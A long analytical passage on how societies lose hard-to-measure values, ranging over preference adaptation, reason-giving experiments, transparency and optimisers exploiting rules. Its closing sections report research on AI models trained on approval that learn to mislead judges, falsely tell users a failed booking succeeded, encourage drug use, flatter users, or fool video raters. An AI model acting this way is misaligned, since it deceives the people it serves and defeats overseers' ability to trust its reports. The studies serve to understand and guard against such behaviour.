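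Asking old people what has changed is only a partial remedy, because they also report losses that didn't happen. In 2023, Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert collected surveys from at least 60 countries, spanning about 70 years, in which people said that others had become less kind and honest over their lifetimes. But people's reports of how those around them were behaving at the time had hardly changed. The fishers' memories are more convincing because they concern something specific, and photographs and catch records from elsewhere show the same kind of decline.

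People's wants can also adapt to what they can get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately learning to live with limits, since the fox doesn't know what has changed his mind. Sen saw a danger in judging people's lives by how satisfied they are. He cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta in which 48.5 per cent of widowers, but only 2.5 per cent of widows, said they were ill or in indifferent health. Widows in Bengal were generally worse off at the time, but a government relying on these answers would have sent doctors to the widowers.

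Unlike the young fishers, someone whose wants have adapted may know that other people have more but lack the sense that she could have it too. Martha Nussbaum describes in *Women and Human Development* (2000) how women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, seemed to feel no anger about having no reliable supply of clean water. After a government programme brought them together to discuss their situation, they began to demand water, electricity and a health visitor. This gives some hope that open discussion can help, though the women needed a programme as well as the freedom to speak.

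The economist Bina Agarwal warns against assuming that quiet people have adapted their wants to their situation. She argues that many women who seem to accept their position know their own interests well and comply because open resistance is dangerous. Some save money in secret. Honest debate, in which nobody punishes people for speaking, would quickly bring out complaints like theirs. The theory that wants adapt also gives officials an excuse to overrule people, because they can dismiss anyone who says she is content as having adapted.

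Value capture can make what people want much narrower, even when they still have all the same options. In *Value Capture* (2024), Nguyen draws on research into American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before a magazine began ranking the schools, applicants had more reason to ask whether they wanted, for example, to do research or to defend poor clients. Once there was a single ranking, many just tried to get into the highest-ranked school that would take them. An applicant who never asked herself what she wanted from the law can't later say that the ranking made her give it up.

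Neth agrees with Nguyen that something goes wrong here but finds it unclear what, since an incomplete proxy can still be useful. He imagines a university department that counts publications. At first the count encourages research, but eventually the staff flood the journals with variations of the same paper. Neth's rule is to stop when things get worse, which requires somebody who still cares whether the papers are good. If everyone has come to judge their work by the count, they will see no reason to stop.

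### When everything looks fine

In all of these cases, someone has had an experience that reveals the loss, or could consult somebody who has. Christiano's reply to Shulman describes a different difficulty, in which videos still look fine after things have gone wrong. The people who rate the videos have normal values and all the words they need, so interviewing them more patiently or showing them old photographs would not help. Christiano thinks AI safety discussions spend too much effort on finding an objective that stops AI from killing people, which he doesn't regard as the important part of the problem. Shulman quoted Christiano's earlier remark that the gap between a world that looks appealing on screen and a good one is "already large today".

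An experiment that Christiano published with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind in 2017 illustrates the problem. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked better. After about 900 choices, the robot had learned to do a backflip, although nobody had written a definition of one. The method is a good way to pass on tacit knowledge, but when the researchers used it to teach a robot hand to grasp an object, the hand moved between the object and the camera, where it only appeared to be grasping it. The footage was genuine, and people approved of it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge.

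That repair was simple because anyone can understand where a hand is. Christiano's reply concerns faults that no extra line in the picture would reveal, but he doesn't give a worked example of one. People have discovered some well-hidden harms. Parents in the 1960s couldn't have told by watching their children that lead from petrol and paint was slightly lowering the children's intelligence. In 1979, Herbert Needleman and colleagues compared the lead in children's milk teeth with their test scores and found the connection. But Needleman already suspected lead, and he could explain the result in a sentence. If a harm depended on how ten thousand automated contracts interacted, there might be no single cause to test for and no short explanation.

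People may be able to recognise a loss once it has happened, even if they don't understand the process that leads to it. A patient who can't follow the chemistry of a slow poison will still understand the outcome, though by then an explanation may be too late to help her. So the further objection that a loss nobody could ever recognise hardly seems to be a loss may not apply here.

### What happens when people give reasons

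People may lose even a clear and sound preference when asked to defend it. In the first experiment in *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students judged strawberry jams, and some of them first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an MIT Press Reader extract from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, gives the results. The ranking by students who didn't write reasons had a correlation of 0.55 with that of trained experts, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, but the correlation was only 0.11 for those who did.

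In the second experiment, 243 students chose among university courses. Those who analysed their reasons, or who worked through every feature of every course, made choices that agreed less with expert opinion. The "experts" here were students who had rated the courses, and the Air Force Academy study gives some reason to doubt such ratings. There is also no reason a student should like the same jam as an expert.

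Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, avoided this difficulty by letting people judge their own choices later. They showed 43 female students five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. The others answered questions about their studies and career plans. Each student then chose a poster to take home. About 25 days later, an experimenter who didn't know which group she was in phoned to ask whether she had kept the poster and hung it up, how much she liked it, and what price she would sell it for.

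| | Gave no reasons | Gave reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the two art posters, out of 9 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Average rating of the three humorous posters, out of 9 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Students who took home an art poster | 20 of 21 | 14 of 22 |
| Later satisfaction, in standard deviations from the average | +0.26 | −0.26 |

It is much easier to say what is amusing about a poster of a cat on a rope than what is good about a Monet. The students wrote down about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them. Their ratings closely followed their reasons, with an average correlation of 0.93. Wilson and colleagues think the reasons faded after a few weeks and the students' usual taste returned.

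Something similar could happen at a council hearing. A client who wants longer visits has to say why, so she mentions that her carer used to make tea. An official offers a cheaper tea service, and the client can't explain why that wouldn't be enough. She may even come to believe that tea was what she wanted. In a related complaint under Christiano's post, a commenter called Zvi said that even on that forum it was nearly impossible to persuade people with concerns that nobody could measure or state explicitly.

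The evidence from these experiments is weaker than their fame suggests. Only eight of the students who gave reasons took home a humorous poster, too few to show that they were the ones who regretted their choice. The effect also seemed weaker in students who had taken more art courses, so an experienced carer might be better able to defend her judgement than a newcomer. Wilson and colleagues say they are not criticising introspection in general. They think that examining one's reasons could help someone overcome a prejudice, and they expect little harm when the real reasons are easy to state, as when judging a can opener.

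Newell and Shanks add two doubts about the jam study. Students may have matched their ratings to their written reasons in order to look consistent. Most of them also tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may have been explaining tastes they no longer remembered clearly. Five students in an early version wrote their reasons straight after each jam and agreed more with the experts, but five people are too few to settle the question. The MIT Press Reader extract also covers a bolder claim, that people make better complex choices if they stop thinking about them. In one early study, 60 per cent of people chose the best car after a distraction, compared with 25 per cent after careful thought. A later experiment with almost 400 people found no such advantage. That result is a reason to be cautious about small, surprising experiments from the same field, though it doesn't refute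 the jam and poster studies, which tested something else.

Whether giving reasons improves people's judgement seems to depend on the task. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, reported that it made people worse at judging the appeal of advertisements but better at estimating quantities such as the length of the Amazon. If this holds generally, asking for reasons will improve a debate about costs but may harm one about what makes a home pleasant.

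The best evidence that people know what drives their choices comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which reports five studies with 1,144 people in all. In the main task, each participant chose 100 times between two homes to rent, or two films, that differed in nine attributes, such as size or traffic noise for homes. Afterwards, participants said how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices. For homes, the average correlation between stated and actual weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, and for films it was 0.57. Specialists in decision-making had predicted 0.44 for homes.

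About half of the people who chose homes had used only one feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed high when these people were excluded. Morris and colleagues also paid other people to study a participant's choices and guess the weights. These observers did clearly worse than the participants themselves, so participants were probably not just inferring their preferences from their own behaviour.

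This is a strong reply to the idea that people don't know why they choose things, but a weaker one to the worry about lost values, because the researchers named the nine features for people. The study shows that people can say how much traffic noise matters to them once it is on a list. A client trying to explain what is missing from her visits first has to work out what it is herself.

### Finding a name, or refusing without one

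People do find such items, sometimes quickly. In May 2020, Elisa Perego, an archaeologist who had fallen ill in Italy, used the phrase "Long Covid" on Twitter for symptoms that lasted months. Doctors had expected most patients to recover within weeks. Thousands of others recognised their own illness in the phrase, and by October 2021 the World Health Organization had published a definition. It helped that the patients could find each other online and point to definite symptoms.

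Naming a vaguer loss can also have practical effects. In the early 2000s, the Australian philosopher Glenn Albrecht talked to people who lived near open-cut coal mines in the Hunter Valley. They felt something like homesickness although they had never left home, and he called this feeling solastalgia. In 2013 a judge refused permission to extend one of the mines, citing the residents' loss of their sense of place among his reasons. The state government then changed its planning rules to give more weight to a mine's economic importance. It later withdrew the change, but a planning commission approved a revised extension in 2015. The mine's economic benefit, which was easier to measure, prevailed even though the residents' loss had a name and a court had recognised it.

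People can reject something without explaining what is wrong with it. Before Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985, it ran taste tests with about 200,000 people, and more of them preferred the new drink. When the new drink replaced the old one, the company received hundreds of thousands of complaints by telephone and letter. It brought the old recipe back after 79 days, even though few of the customers could have said in advance what the taste tests had missed.

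In *This outcome feels right!*, participants first rated some options, and in a later session a coin flip suggested one of them. They felt better about the suggestion if they had rated that option more highly, so their feelings were a reliable guide to their earlier preferences. But people who flipped a coin didn't make choices that matched those preferences better than people who hadn't. This small-scale result suggests that people may correctly sense that something is wrong without changing what they do.

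Rejecting the new Coke was easy because everyone remembered the old one, the change came on a single day, and the company still had the recipe. The city's clients might also revolt if their visits dropped from an hour to ten minutes overnight, but if the visits shrink by a minute a month, they may never refuse. A city could make the change noticeable by bringing back the old visits in one district for three months every few years, then asking people which arrangement they wanted to keep. They would only need to choose, as the judges of the backflip did.

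### Whether AI can help people say what they value

Christiano's critics hoped that AI would improve human reasoning, and helping people put their values into words would be a good place to start. The Habermas Machine is one of the best-known attempts to do this. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and described it in *Science* in 2024. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system applies a voting rule to these predicted rankings to choose a statement, then revises it after the members criticise it.

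More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. In a direct comparison, participants preferred the system's statement to one by a human mediator 56 per cent of the time, but the mediators were ordinary participants, and a professional might have done better. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The system also gave weight to minority criticisms when it revised its drafts, so it didn't simply repeat the majority's view. But it starts from opinions that people have already managed to write down, so it can find wording that a group will accept without finding out what nobody has said.

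A study of "moral graphs" from the same year tried to probe people's values more deeply. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman, with funding from OpenAI, recruited 500 Americans to discuss how a chatbot should answer difficult requests, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot asked each participant what they would pay attention to in such a case, and turned the answers into a short description of a value. Participants then read stories in which someone moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. The researchers used these judgements to link the values into a network. Some of the highest-ranked values came from people with relevant experience, such as women who had themselves looked for advice about abortion, although nobody had marked them as experts. About 89 per cent of participants felt the process had represented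 them well, and a similar share thought the result fair.

These figures are encouraging, but they come from ratings people gave straight after the conversation. Belinda Li and colleagues used a stricter test in a paper first released in 2023 and published in 2025. They had a language model question people about, for example, when it would be acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, then checked how well a model could predict the same person's answers to new cases. The interviews were often more informative than instructions people had written themselves, and participants said the questions had raised considerations they hadn't thought of.

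AI interviews have since become much larger. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had interviewed 1,250 professionals about their use of AI at work, and that about 97 per cent felt the conversation had captured their thoughts well. Yet 65 per cent of the general workforce in the sample said they mainly used AI to assist them rather than to do tasks for them, while Anthropic's usage records showed a nearly even split between the two. The comparison is rough, because the records covered different people and some users may rework what Claude gives them. Still, someone can be satisfied with an interview that doesn't give an accurate picture of what she does. In 2026 Anthropic published a second round with about 81,000 users from more than 150 countries. No team of human interviewers could have held so many conversations so cheaply, but software also has to sort that many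 answers. The remarks most likely to be lost in sorting are those that fit no category, and these may be the first signs of a loss that people can't yet name.

The other danger is that the tool supplies the words. In a 2025 study, Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues asked 118 people from India and the United States to write about subjects such as their favourite food and festival. Some had suggestions from an AI writing assistant, which tended to propose American answers such as pizza and Christmas. With its help, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans and left out distinctive details, though nobody had tried to persuade them. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues gave more than 2,500 people an assistant that favoured one side of a political question. The participants' own opinions moved towards that side, even when they were warned about the bias.

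People may not notice when the words aren't theirs. In a Swedish experiment from 2012, Lars Hall and colleagues asked 160 people to fill in a questionnaire on moral issues, then secretly reversed the meaning of two of the statements they had answered. When asked to explain their views, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed answer, and many argued for it. Suppose a chatbot tells the lonely client that she values "meaningful connection with a consistent care provider". She may well agree and repeat the phrase to the council, although she really misses having someone to tease. The council could then send her the same carer for ten minutes every day and think it had met her need.

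Developers could make this worse by training the tool on how well people feel it has understood them. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did, and that users rated the flattering answers more highly. A tool trained on such ratings would be good at producing phrases that people are glad to adopt. That would be corrupt, by the definition of manipulation used so far, if people dropped the phrases once they knew how the tool had chosen them.

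Researchers can test for this by having two systems with different habits of speech interview the same person, then checking whether both interviews lead to the same value. They could also let people make a real choice based on what the system helped them say, then phone them months later to ask whether they were still happy with it, as in the poster experiment. That is slower and more expensive than asking for a rating at the end of the conversation.

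## Does open argument itself favour what can be counted?

Suppose the lonely client does find the right words, and her carer agrees. They still have to convince councillors who have never needed home care and who oversee forty other services. The councillors can check whether a visit took place on time, but not whether it did the client any good. If they insist on evidence they can check, an honest debate may push the city back towards the measure that led to shorter visits.

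### Reasons that outsiders can't judge

In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen argues that this danger arises whenever experts have to justify themselves to the general public, as public transparency requires. In his view, non-experts can't assess many of the experts' actual reasons, so experts come under pressure to offer reasons that anyone can follow, and this pressure distorts what they say and do.

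The argument depends mostly on the claim that outsiders can't assess expert reasons. Sometimes the reasoning is written out in full, but only a trained reader can tell whether it is sound, as with a climate model. Sometimes it is tacit, like the experienced nurses' sense that a baby had an infection. Nguyen doesn't think the public is stupid. Even a public made up entirely of experts would have the same trouble, because a nuclear physicist knows little about farming. Overseers are also short of time. A scientist who becomes a chief executive could judge her company's research but may not have time to read it.

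One of his examples is Charity Navigator, which rates American charities. For much of its history, it relied heavily on how little a charity spent on its own staff and offices. Donors thought this was a sensible test, so charities competed to cut those costs, until some had too few people to do their work well. In another case, members of Congress suspected the National Endowment for the Arts of favouritism and complained that the plays it funded had sold few tickets. The endowment could have replied that the plays were daring or brilliant, but Congress had no way to tell a sincere judgement from a favour to a friend.

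An arts funder in this position can invent reasons for the record and go on choosing as before. The philosopher Onora O'Neill warned of this kind of deception in her 2002 Reith Lectures. Nguyen thinks the damage can go further. The funder might consider only plays that will sell a certain number of tickets and pick the best of those, or it might start choosing plays for their ticket sales.

Honest debate rules out the invented reasons, although they do the least harm to the plays. An honest funder can still say, "I can't explain this to you, but I think it's good." If the public accepts that answer, the funder can keep funding the same work. Otherwise, it is more likely to change what it funds, because it can't invent a reason.

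People might accept an official's judgment more often in a society without manipulation, because they would have less reason to suspect a lie. But an official can sincerely overrate her friends' work. Nguyen points out that outsiders have great difficulty telling corruption from the pursuit of a subtle good, and it is also hard for them to tell honest bias from that pursuit.

Nguyen makes a similar argument about reasons that people understand only through shared experience. At a university he knew, a support programme for LGBTQ+ students wanted rooms that only those students could use. Administrators understood the request in outline but gave more weight to avoiding a discriminatory practice. He thinks they didn't feel the full force of reasons that were obvious to people who had lived with harassment. That may be right, but people can also understand a reason fully and still think another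 matters more.

To reduce the pressure, the public could set a general goal, such as a good education, and let experts work out what it means. It could also ask other experts to do the checking, for example by having experienced carers from another city sit in on visits and report to the council. Either way, the public has to trust somebody it can't fully check. Nguyen accepts this, and doesn't want to abolish transparency, which he thinks also exposes corruption and incompetence. He chose his cases to show the most intrusive kind of oversight, so we can't tell from them how common the damage is. He also admits that anyone can test some kinds of work, for example by seeing whether a bridge stays up.

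### Why officials turn to numbers

Nguyen takes part of his case from the historian Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995). For over a century, the US Army Corps of Engineers planned public works without cost-benefit analysis, relying on its engineers' judgement of many different considerations. Porter argues that the Corps adopted cost-benefit analysis because members of Congress kept accusing it of choosing projects to favour particular states, and a calculation that outsiders could audit was a better defence than an appeal to experience. A professional love of numbers can't explain the change, because the Corps had been staffed by engineers all along.

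Porter concluded that officials turn to numbers when others distrust them and they are too weak to resist. He called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." Distrust is therefore a more likely cause of the reliance on numbers than free speech. The Soviet officials who judged a nail factory by its output didn't answer to a free press, but they too were supervising work they couldn't see. Open debate adds to the pressure to use numbers by giving more people the right to ask for an explanation.

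To compare costs with benefits, officials have to put unlike things on one scale, a process sociologists call commensuration. A planner might value an hour of travel at $15 and a flooded farm at its market price. People who know nothing about farming or roads can then join the argument. But the common scale leaves out whatever made the farm different from a sum of money, and it implies that enough saved travel time would make up for losing the farm. In the worked example with income and friendship, this is the assumption that the two goods are perfect substitutes.

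Some people reject the scale itself. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that part of being a friend is refusing to treat the friendship as exchangeable for money. The sociologist Wendy Espeland describes a public dispute of this kind in *The Struggle for Water* (1998). The US government wanted to build the Orme Dam in Arizona, which would have flooded much of the Yavapai people's reservation at Fort McDowell. In 1976 the residents voted by 144 to 57 against selling the land. Many objected to putting any price on it, because the land was part of who they were. In 1981 the government chose a plan without the dam. Espeland also gives some of the credit to planners whose formal comparison made officials take the alternatives seriously, so calculation helped the residents even though many of them rejected its terms.

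### Why elections reward visible results

Voters can also neglect an important good when they reason correctly from what they see. Mani and Mukand (2007), in *Democracy, visibility and public good provision*, model a government that provides two public goods and wants to stay in office. The result for each good is

z = τ + e + ε,

where τ is the government's competence, e is the effort and money it puts into that good, and ε is chance. Chance has a larger variance, σ², for the less visible good. A good can be less visible because its results are hard to observe, or because many other things affect them. Literacy is easy to measure, for instance, but it also depends on parents and teachers.

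Voters see the results but not how the government divided its resources. They want a competent government, so they judge it by both results, weighting each in inverse proportion to its variance, σ². The government therefore gains more from a good result that voters can confidently credit to it. However much voters value each good, the government does best when the marginal cost of effort on the more visible good, divided by the marginal cost on the less visible one, equals the variance for the less visible good divided by the variance for the more visible one.

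Suppose the goods are bridges and preschools, and the standard deviation of chance is twice as large for preschools, so the variance is four times as large. If the cost of effort on each good rises with the square of the effort, the government puts four times as much effort into bridges as into preschools. It does this even if voters care four times as much about preschools, when the best division would be four to one in favour of preschools.

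The voters in this model know that the government favours bridges and allow for it, so on average the extra effort on bridges gains the government no reputation. But if it moved effort to preschools, voters would see worse bridges than they expected and take this as a sign of incompetence. The incentive to favour bridges therefore remains even when voters understand it and nobody misleads them.

The assumption that voters can't see the allocation is harder to defend in a society with honest debate. Mani and Mukand defend it mainly for developing countries, where many voters can't read and published budgets are unreliable. If voters in the model could see everything the government put in, they would subtract it from the results. Because they judge only competence, nothing the government did, including building bridges, would then improve its reputation. Real voters, however, could reject a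 party for cutting preschools. The model is therefore more convincing about effort and attention, which stay hidden even when the government publishes its accounts.

In Mani and Mukand's model, the government works harder overall as elections become more likely, but the gap between the more and less visible goods widens if they compete for resources and costs don't rise too steeply. The less visible good may still get more than before, in which case people miss out on a possible gain but aren't worse off.

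In a second version of the model, competence also makes effort more productive. If voters expect the government to neglect preschools, they attribute a good result to luck, so the government has little reason to try. Campaigns that raise expectations can break this pattern. Once democracy passes an intermediate level, the gap between the goods narrows. Mani and Mukand mention Sri Lanka and the Indian state of Kerala, which did much better on literacy and child survival than neighbouring places with similar political systems. Public argument may therefore cause part of the neglect at first and later help to end it.

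Their evidence is thin. They cite a cross-country comparison in which democracies vaccinated a smaller share of people than autocracies, but the countries also differed in other ways. An earlier version of the paper, *Democracy and Visibility* (Mani and Mukand, 2000), presented evidence on public goods in countries at different levels of democracy. The published paper leaves tests of government spending to future work.

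A later study by the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra gives better support. In 2009 they reported that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that each dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Damage is easy to count in dollars, so difficulty of measurement doesn't explain why voters failed to reward preparation. Its benefits came late, as disasters that did less harm. A benefit can therefore be countable without being visible, and a figure can sometimes help a neglected good by making it visible.

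### What discretion can hide

Parents whose babies had heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England couldn't judge the surgeons' technique, and trusted the experts' judgement. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist who joined the hospital in 1988, became worried about how many children were dying and collected figures on the results. A public inquiry reported in 2001 that between 1991 and 1995, about 30 to 35 more children under one had died there than would have died at a typical unit. Outsiders couldn't see how poor the results were until someone counted the deaths.

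Death rates can also distort surgery when they become a public score, because surgeons can improve their scores by refusing the patients who most need them. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing results for heart bypass operations in the early 1990s. In 2003, David Dranove and colleagues reported that surgeons and hospitals had responded by choosing healthier patients, and that sicker patients had done worse. The figures at Bristol did more good partly because, like the crime survey, they weren't a target.

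Nguyen's argument allows for such checks. He thinks close oversight makes most sense when the stakes are high and there is good reason to suspect bias, and he also supports it when the experts lack some of the knowledge they need. His example is COMPAS, software that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. Its developers may know a great deal about machine learning without being experts on fairness, and the people who live with the results may know more about fairness than they do.

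### Putting a price on an oil spill

In March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Fishers could claim for the catch they lost, but most Americans who cared about the damage had never visited the area and never would. The dead otters and ruined shore had no market price, so a claim limited to market losses would have included nothing for them.

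The state of Alaska hired a team of economists, led by Richard Carson, to put a price on the Exxon Valdez oil spill. In 1991, their interviewers told 1,043 people across the United States about the spill and about a plan to use escort ships to prevent another like it over the next ten years. Each person said whether they would vote for the plan if it cost their household a certain amount in a one-time tax. The median household would pay about $31. Multiplying that by roughly 91 million households gave a total of about $2.8 billion.

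In 1991, before the study came out, Exxon agreed to pay $900 million in civil damages. It is hard to say how much the survey affected the settlement, but the prospect of such a figure gave Exxon a reason to settle rather than let a court decide.

Exxon also paid for research that made the method look unreliable. William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If people had been pricing the birds, they should have offered much more to save a hundred times as many. They were probably expressing concern for birds in general.

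In 1993 a government panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded that careful surveys could produce a number reliable enough for a court to start from. A year later, Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman replied that such a number was worse than none. Exxon funded the bird study, which is a reason to check it carefully but not to ignore it. The study suggests that a survey can show that people care about a loss without showing how much the loss matters.

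Putting a price on harm also lets a company compare it with profit. A company that maximises profit will accept spills if it expects to pay less in damages than safer ships would cost.

### A canyon that people refused to trade

In the 1960s, the US government planned two dams on the Colorado River in and near the Grand Canyon. Electricity from the dams would help pay for a project to carry water to central Arizona. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, bought full-page newspaper advertisements against the dams in June 1966. When supporters claimed that the reservoirs would let tourists see the canyon by boat, the club asked whether the Sistine Chapel should also be flooded to bring visitors closer to the ceiling. The club's experts also told Congress that the region could get its power more cheaply elsewhere.

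In 1968 Congress approved the water project without either dam. It also blocked licences for other hydroelectric dams on that stretch of the river unless it later decided otherwise. Nobody had to put a dollar value on the canyon to win the argument or to follow the rule afterwards. This is a good example of an open society protecting something its members couldn't measure.

The project still needed power for its pumps, so the government took a share of nearly a quarter in a large coal-fired power station near the upper end of the canyon. The station started running in 1974, and its smoke added to the haze that spoiled the view. The ban on dams had protected the river but not the air above it. After another long public argument, the Environmental Protection Agency ordered the station in 1991 to cut its sulphur emissions by 90 per cent. It closed in 2019.

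### Rules against an optimiser that follows the letter

The planners turned to coal because they needed power and the rule allowed it, not because they wanted to spoil the canyon. A much stronger optimiser would search for such options far more thoroughly, so the wording of the protection matters.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that anything missing from a proxy falls to its lowest possible value. A firm boundary, such as a right or a protected place, can help a lot by raising that lowest value. In the worked example, the society's value under √(m·h) fell to zero. If a law had kept time with friends at 2 units or above, the society would have ended with 18 units of income and a value of 6, out of a possible 10.

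This protection works best when anyone can see a breach, such as a dam built in a protected canyon. Friendship is much harder to write into law. If the city requires home visits to last at least 45 minutes, a scheduling system could comply by having carers spend the last half hour filling in forms for their next client, leaving the current one just as lonely.

Courts can sometimes enforce the purpose of a rule instead of its wording. In 1928 an American taxpayer, Evelyn Gregory, set up a company, moved some shares through it and dissolved it within a week to pay less tax. The steps matched the wording of the tax code, but in 1935 the Supreme Court ruled against her because the arrangement had no business purpose and wasn't what the law meant by a reorganisation. Enforcing a rule's purpose makes it harder to exploit, but settling this one simple scheme took about seven years. A system that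 produced thousands of new schemes a day could keep the courts permanently behind, especially if judges couldn't understand the schemes.

A doctor's or teacher's discretion has no exact wording to exploit, because it depends on what that person cares about. This protection disappears if an optimiser makes the decision instead. The public could give an AI system a general goal, as Nguyen suggests doing with human experts, but this would work only if the system really had that goal. Ngo and Christiano disagreed about whether training would produce such a system.

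An optimiser can also follow a rule while openly campaigning to change it. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped work on Tennessee's nearly finished Tellico Dam because the dam threatened a small fish, the snail darter. The following year, Congress exempted the dam from the law protecting the fish. A constitutional right is usually harder to repeal, which gives its defenders more time to object.

A right to refuse may hold up better than a list of forbidden acts, because the person using it doesn't have to give reasons. The Yavapai could vote against selling their land without proving what it was worth. Similarly, the city could let clients keep their carer unless they agreed to a change. But the scheduling system could still tell a client, truthfully, that she would wait three weeks for each visit if she kept her carer, while a new one could come tomorrow. To protect her choice, the city would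 also have to limit how long the system could make her wait.

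## Would public debate stay honest while everything around it is optimised?

A client can use a right to refuse well only if she knows her options. Councillors who write rules and voters who judge those rules need accurate information too. If a scheduling system can influence what these people believe, it may not have to look for gaps in a rule, because it can persuade them that no rule is needed. The pressure that shortens home visits could therefore also corrupt the debate about them.

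### Why changing beliefs can be the cheapest option

Suppose the city decides that punctuality is too narrow a measure and adds a satisfaction survey. Giving each of its 2,000 clients an extra quarter of an hour a day would cost about £3.65 million a year at £20 an hour. A cheerful text message on the morning of the survey costs a few pence. If the system tries a thousand messages and keeps the one that produces the highest ratings, it may raise the score as much as longer visits would. That message might truthfully say that carers have arrived on time for 31 days in a row, but leave out that they now stay for only ten minutes.

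Any score that depends on what people believe can be raised this way, including sales, votes and the number of complaints. The warning about tampered cameras in the comments on Christiano's post is based on the same reasoning. Making a camera show a good outcome is easier than achieving one, because there are far fewer limits on what reaches a sensor. The clients in the city play the same role as the sensors in that argument.

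The argument is weaker when people soon discover the truth. If a restaurant falsely advertises wonderful soup, customers will find out when they taste it. The argument is also weaker when a machine produces the score directly, such as by checking whether a program passes its tests, because people's beliefs then affect the score less. Deception works best when people can't check a claim or will learn the truth only years later, as is the case for most of Christiano's hard-to-measure goals.

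Honesty is hard to measure too. An inspector can count false statements, but a message without any can still manipulate people if it works only because they don't know how and why the sender chose it. To test the city's text message, a researcher would have to explain to some clients how the system had selected it, then compare their ratings with everyone else's. Nobody could do that for every message the system sends. A reward for high ratings will therefore draw effort away from honesty, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

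Ngo accepted part of this argument. He thought manipulation was unusually well suited to trial and error, because there are many people to practise on, each attempt depends little on the rest of the world, and human psychology changes slowly enough for old data to stay useful. But he thought a system would need broad planning to hide its failures from surveys and critics. He expected governments to ban the worst kind of manipulation quickly, since powerful people would be its most valuable targets. He thought detection tools would lag slightly behind but might become as common as spam filters. He considered mass propaganda weaker but harder to ban, and expected addictive AI to be a large public health problem rather than a catastrophe.

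### What models learn from approval

Two studies from 2024 gave early evidence that training a model on people's approval can teach it to mislead them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs. A second model, which had learned from human judgements which answers people tend to like, scored the story answers, and training favoured those with high scores. For the programs, the reward was passing the two easiest tests, because people judging programs usually ran only a few simple tests. The researchers then paid people to judge whether the models' work was correct, allowing three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

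| Task | Rise in human approval, in percentage points | Wrong judgements before training | Wrong judgements after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward based on general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Stories, reward based on judgements of this task | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

People approved of more answers than before, but the answers were rarely more accurate. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and to write programs that passed simple tests but were harder to read.

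These results now look much less secure. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the original code cut the stories so short that the model could not have found the answer in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The model that supplied the reward was not given the story. They reran only one set-up, using a newer model, giving both models the full text and making some smaller changes. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. They did not repeat the study with human judges. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the original experiment measured how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

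The flaw makes the experiment a poor guide to cases where the facts are available. It is still informative about cases where neither the system nor its judges can tell what is true, because the system can then learn only how to sound convincing. Christiano expected people to become such judges late in his story, when they rate footage they don't understand.

Carroll had also worked on the other early study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users rather than paid judges. In one task, the tool for booking tickets failed. Users gave poor ratings when the model reported the failure, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another task, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement.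 Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded such answers, the model learned to identify those users from what they had said about themselves, and responded appropriately to everyone else.

The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking model stopped lying about tickets but began to talk users out of travelling, for example with questions about whether they really wanted to go to New York in such bad weather. Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the model's results on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

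The booking model hid a failure without the broad planning that Ngo thought necessary. It only had to repeat whatever had earned a good rating. But it deceived one customer for a short time, and a traveller who arrives at the airport without a ticket will complain. One who was talked out of the trip probably won't, so Ngo's surveys would be less likely to reveal that kind of manipulation. The experiment used only simulated users, and the researchers instructed them to reward bad answers, so it can't show how common such users are.

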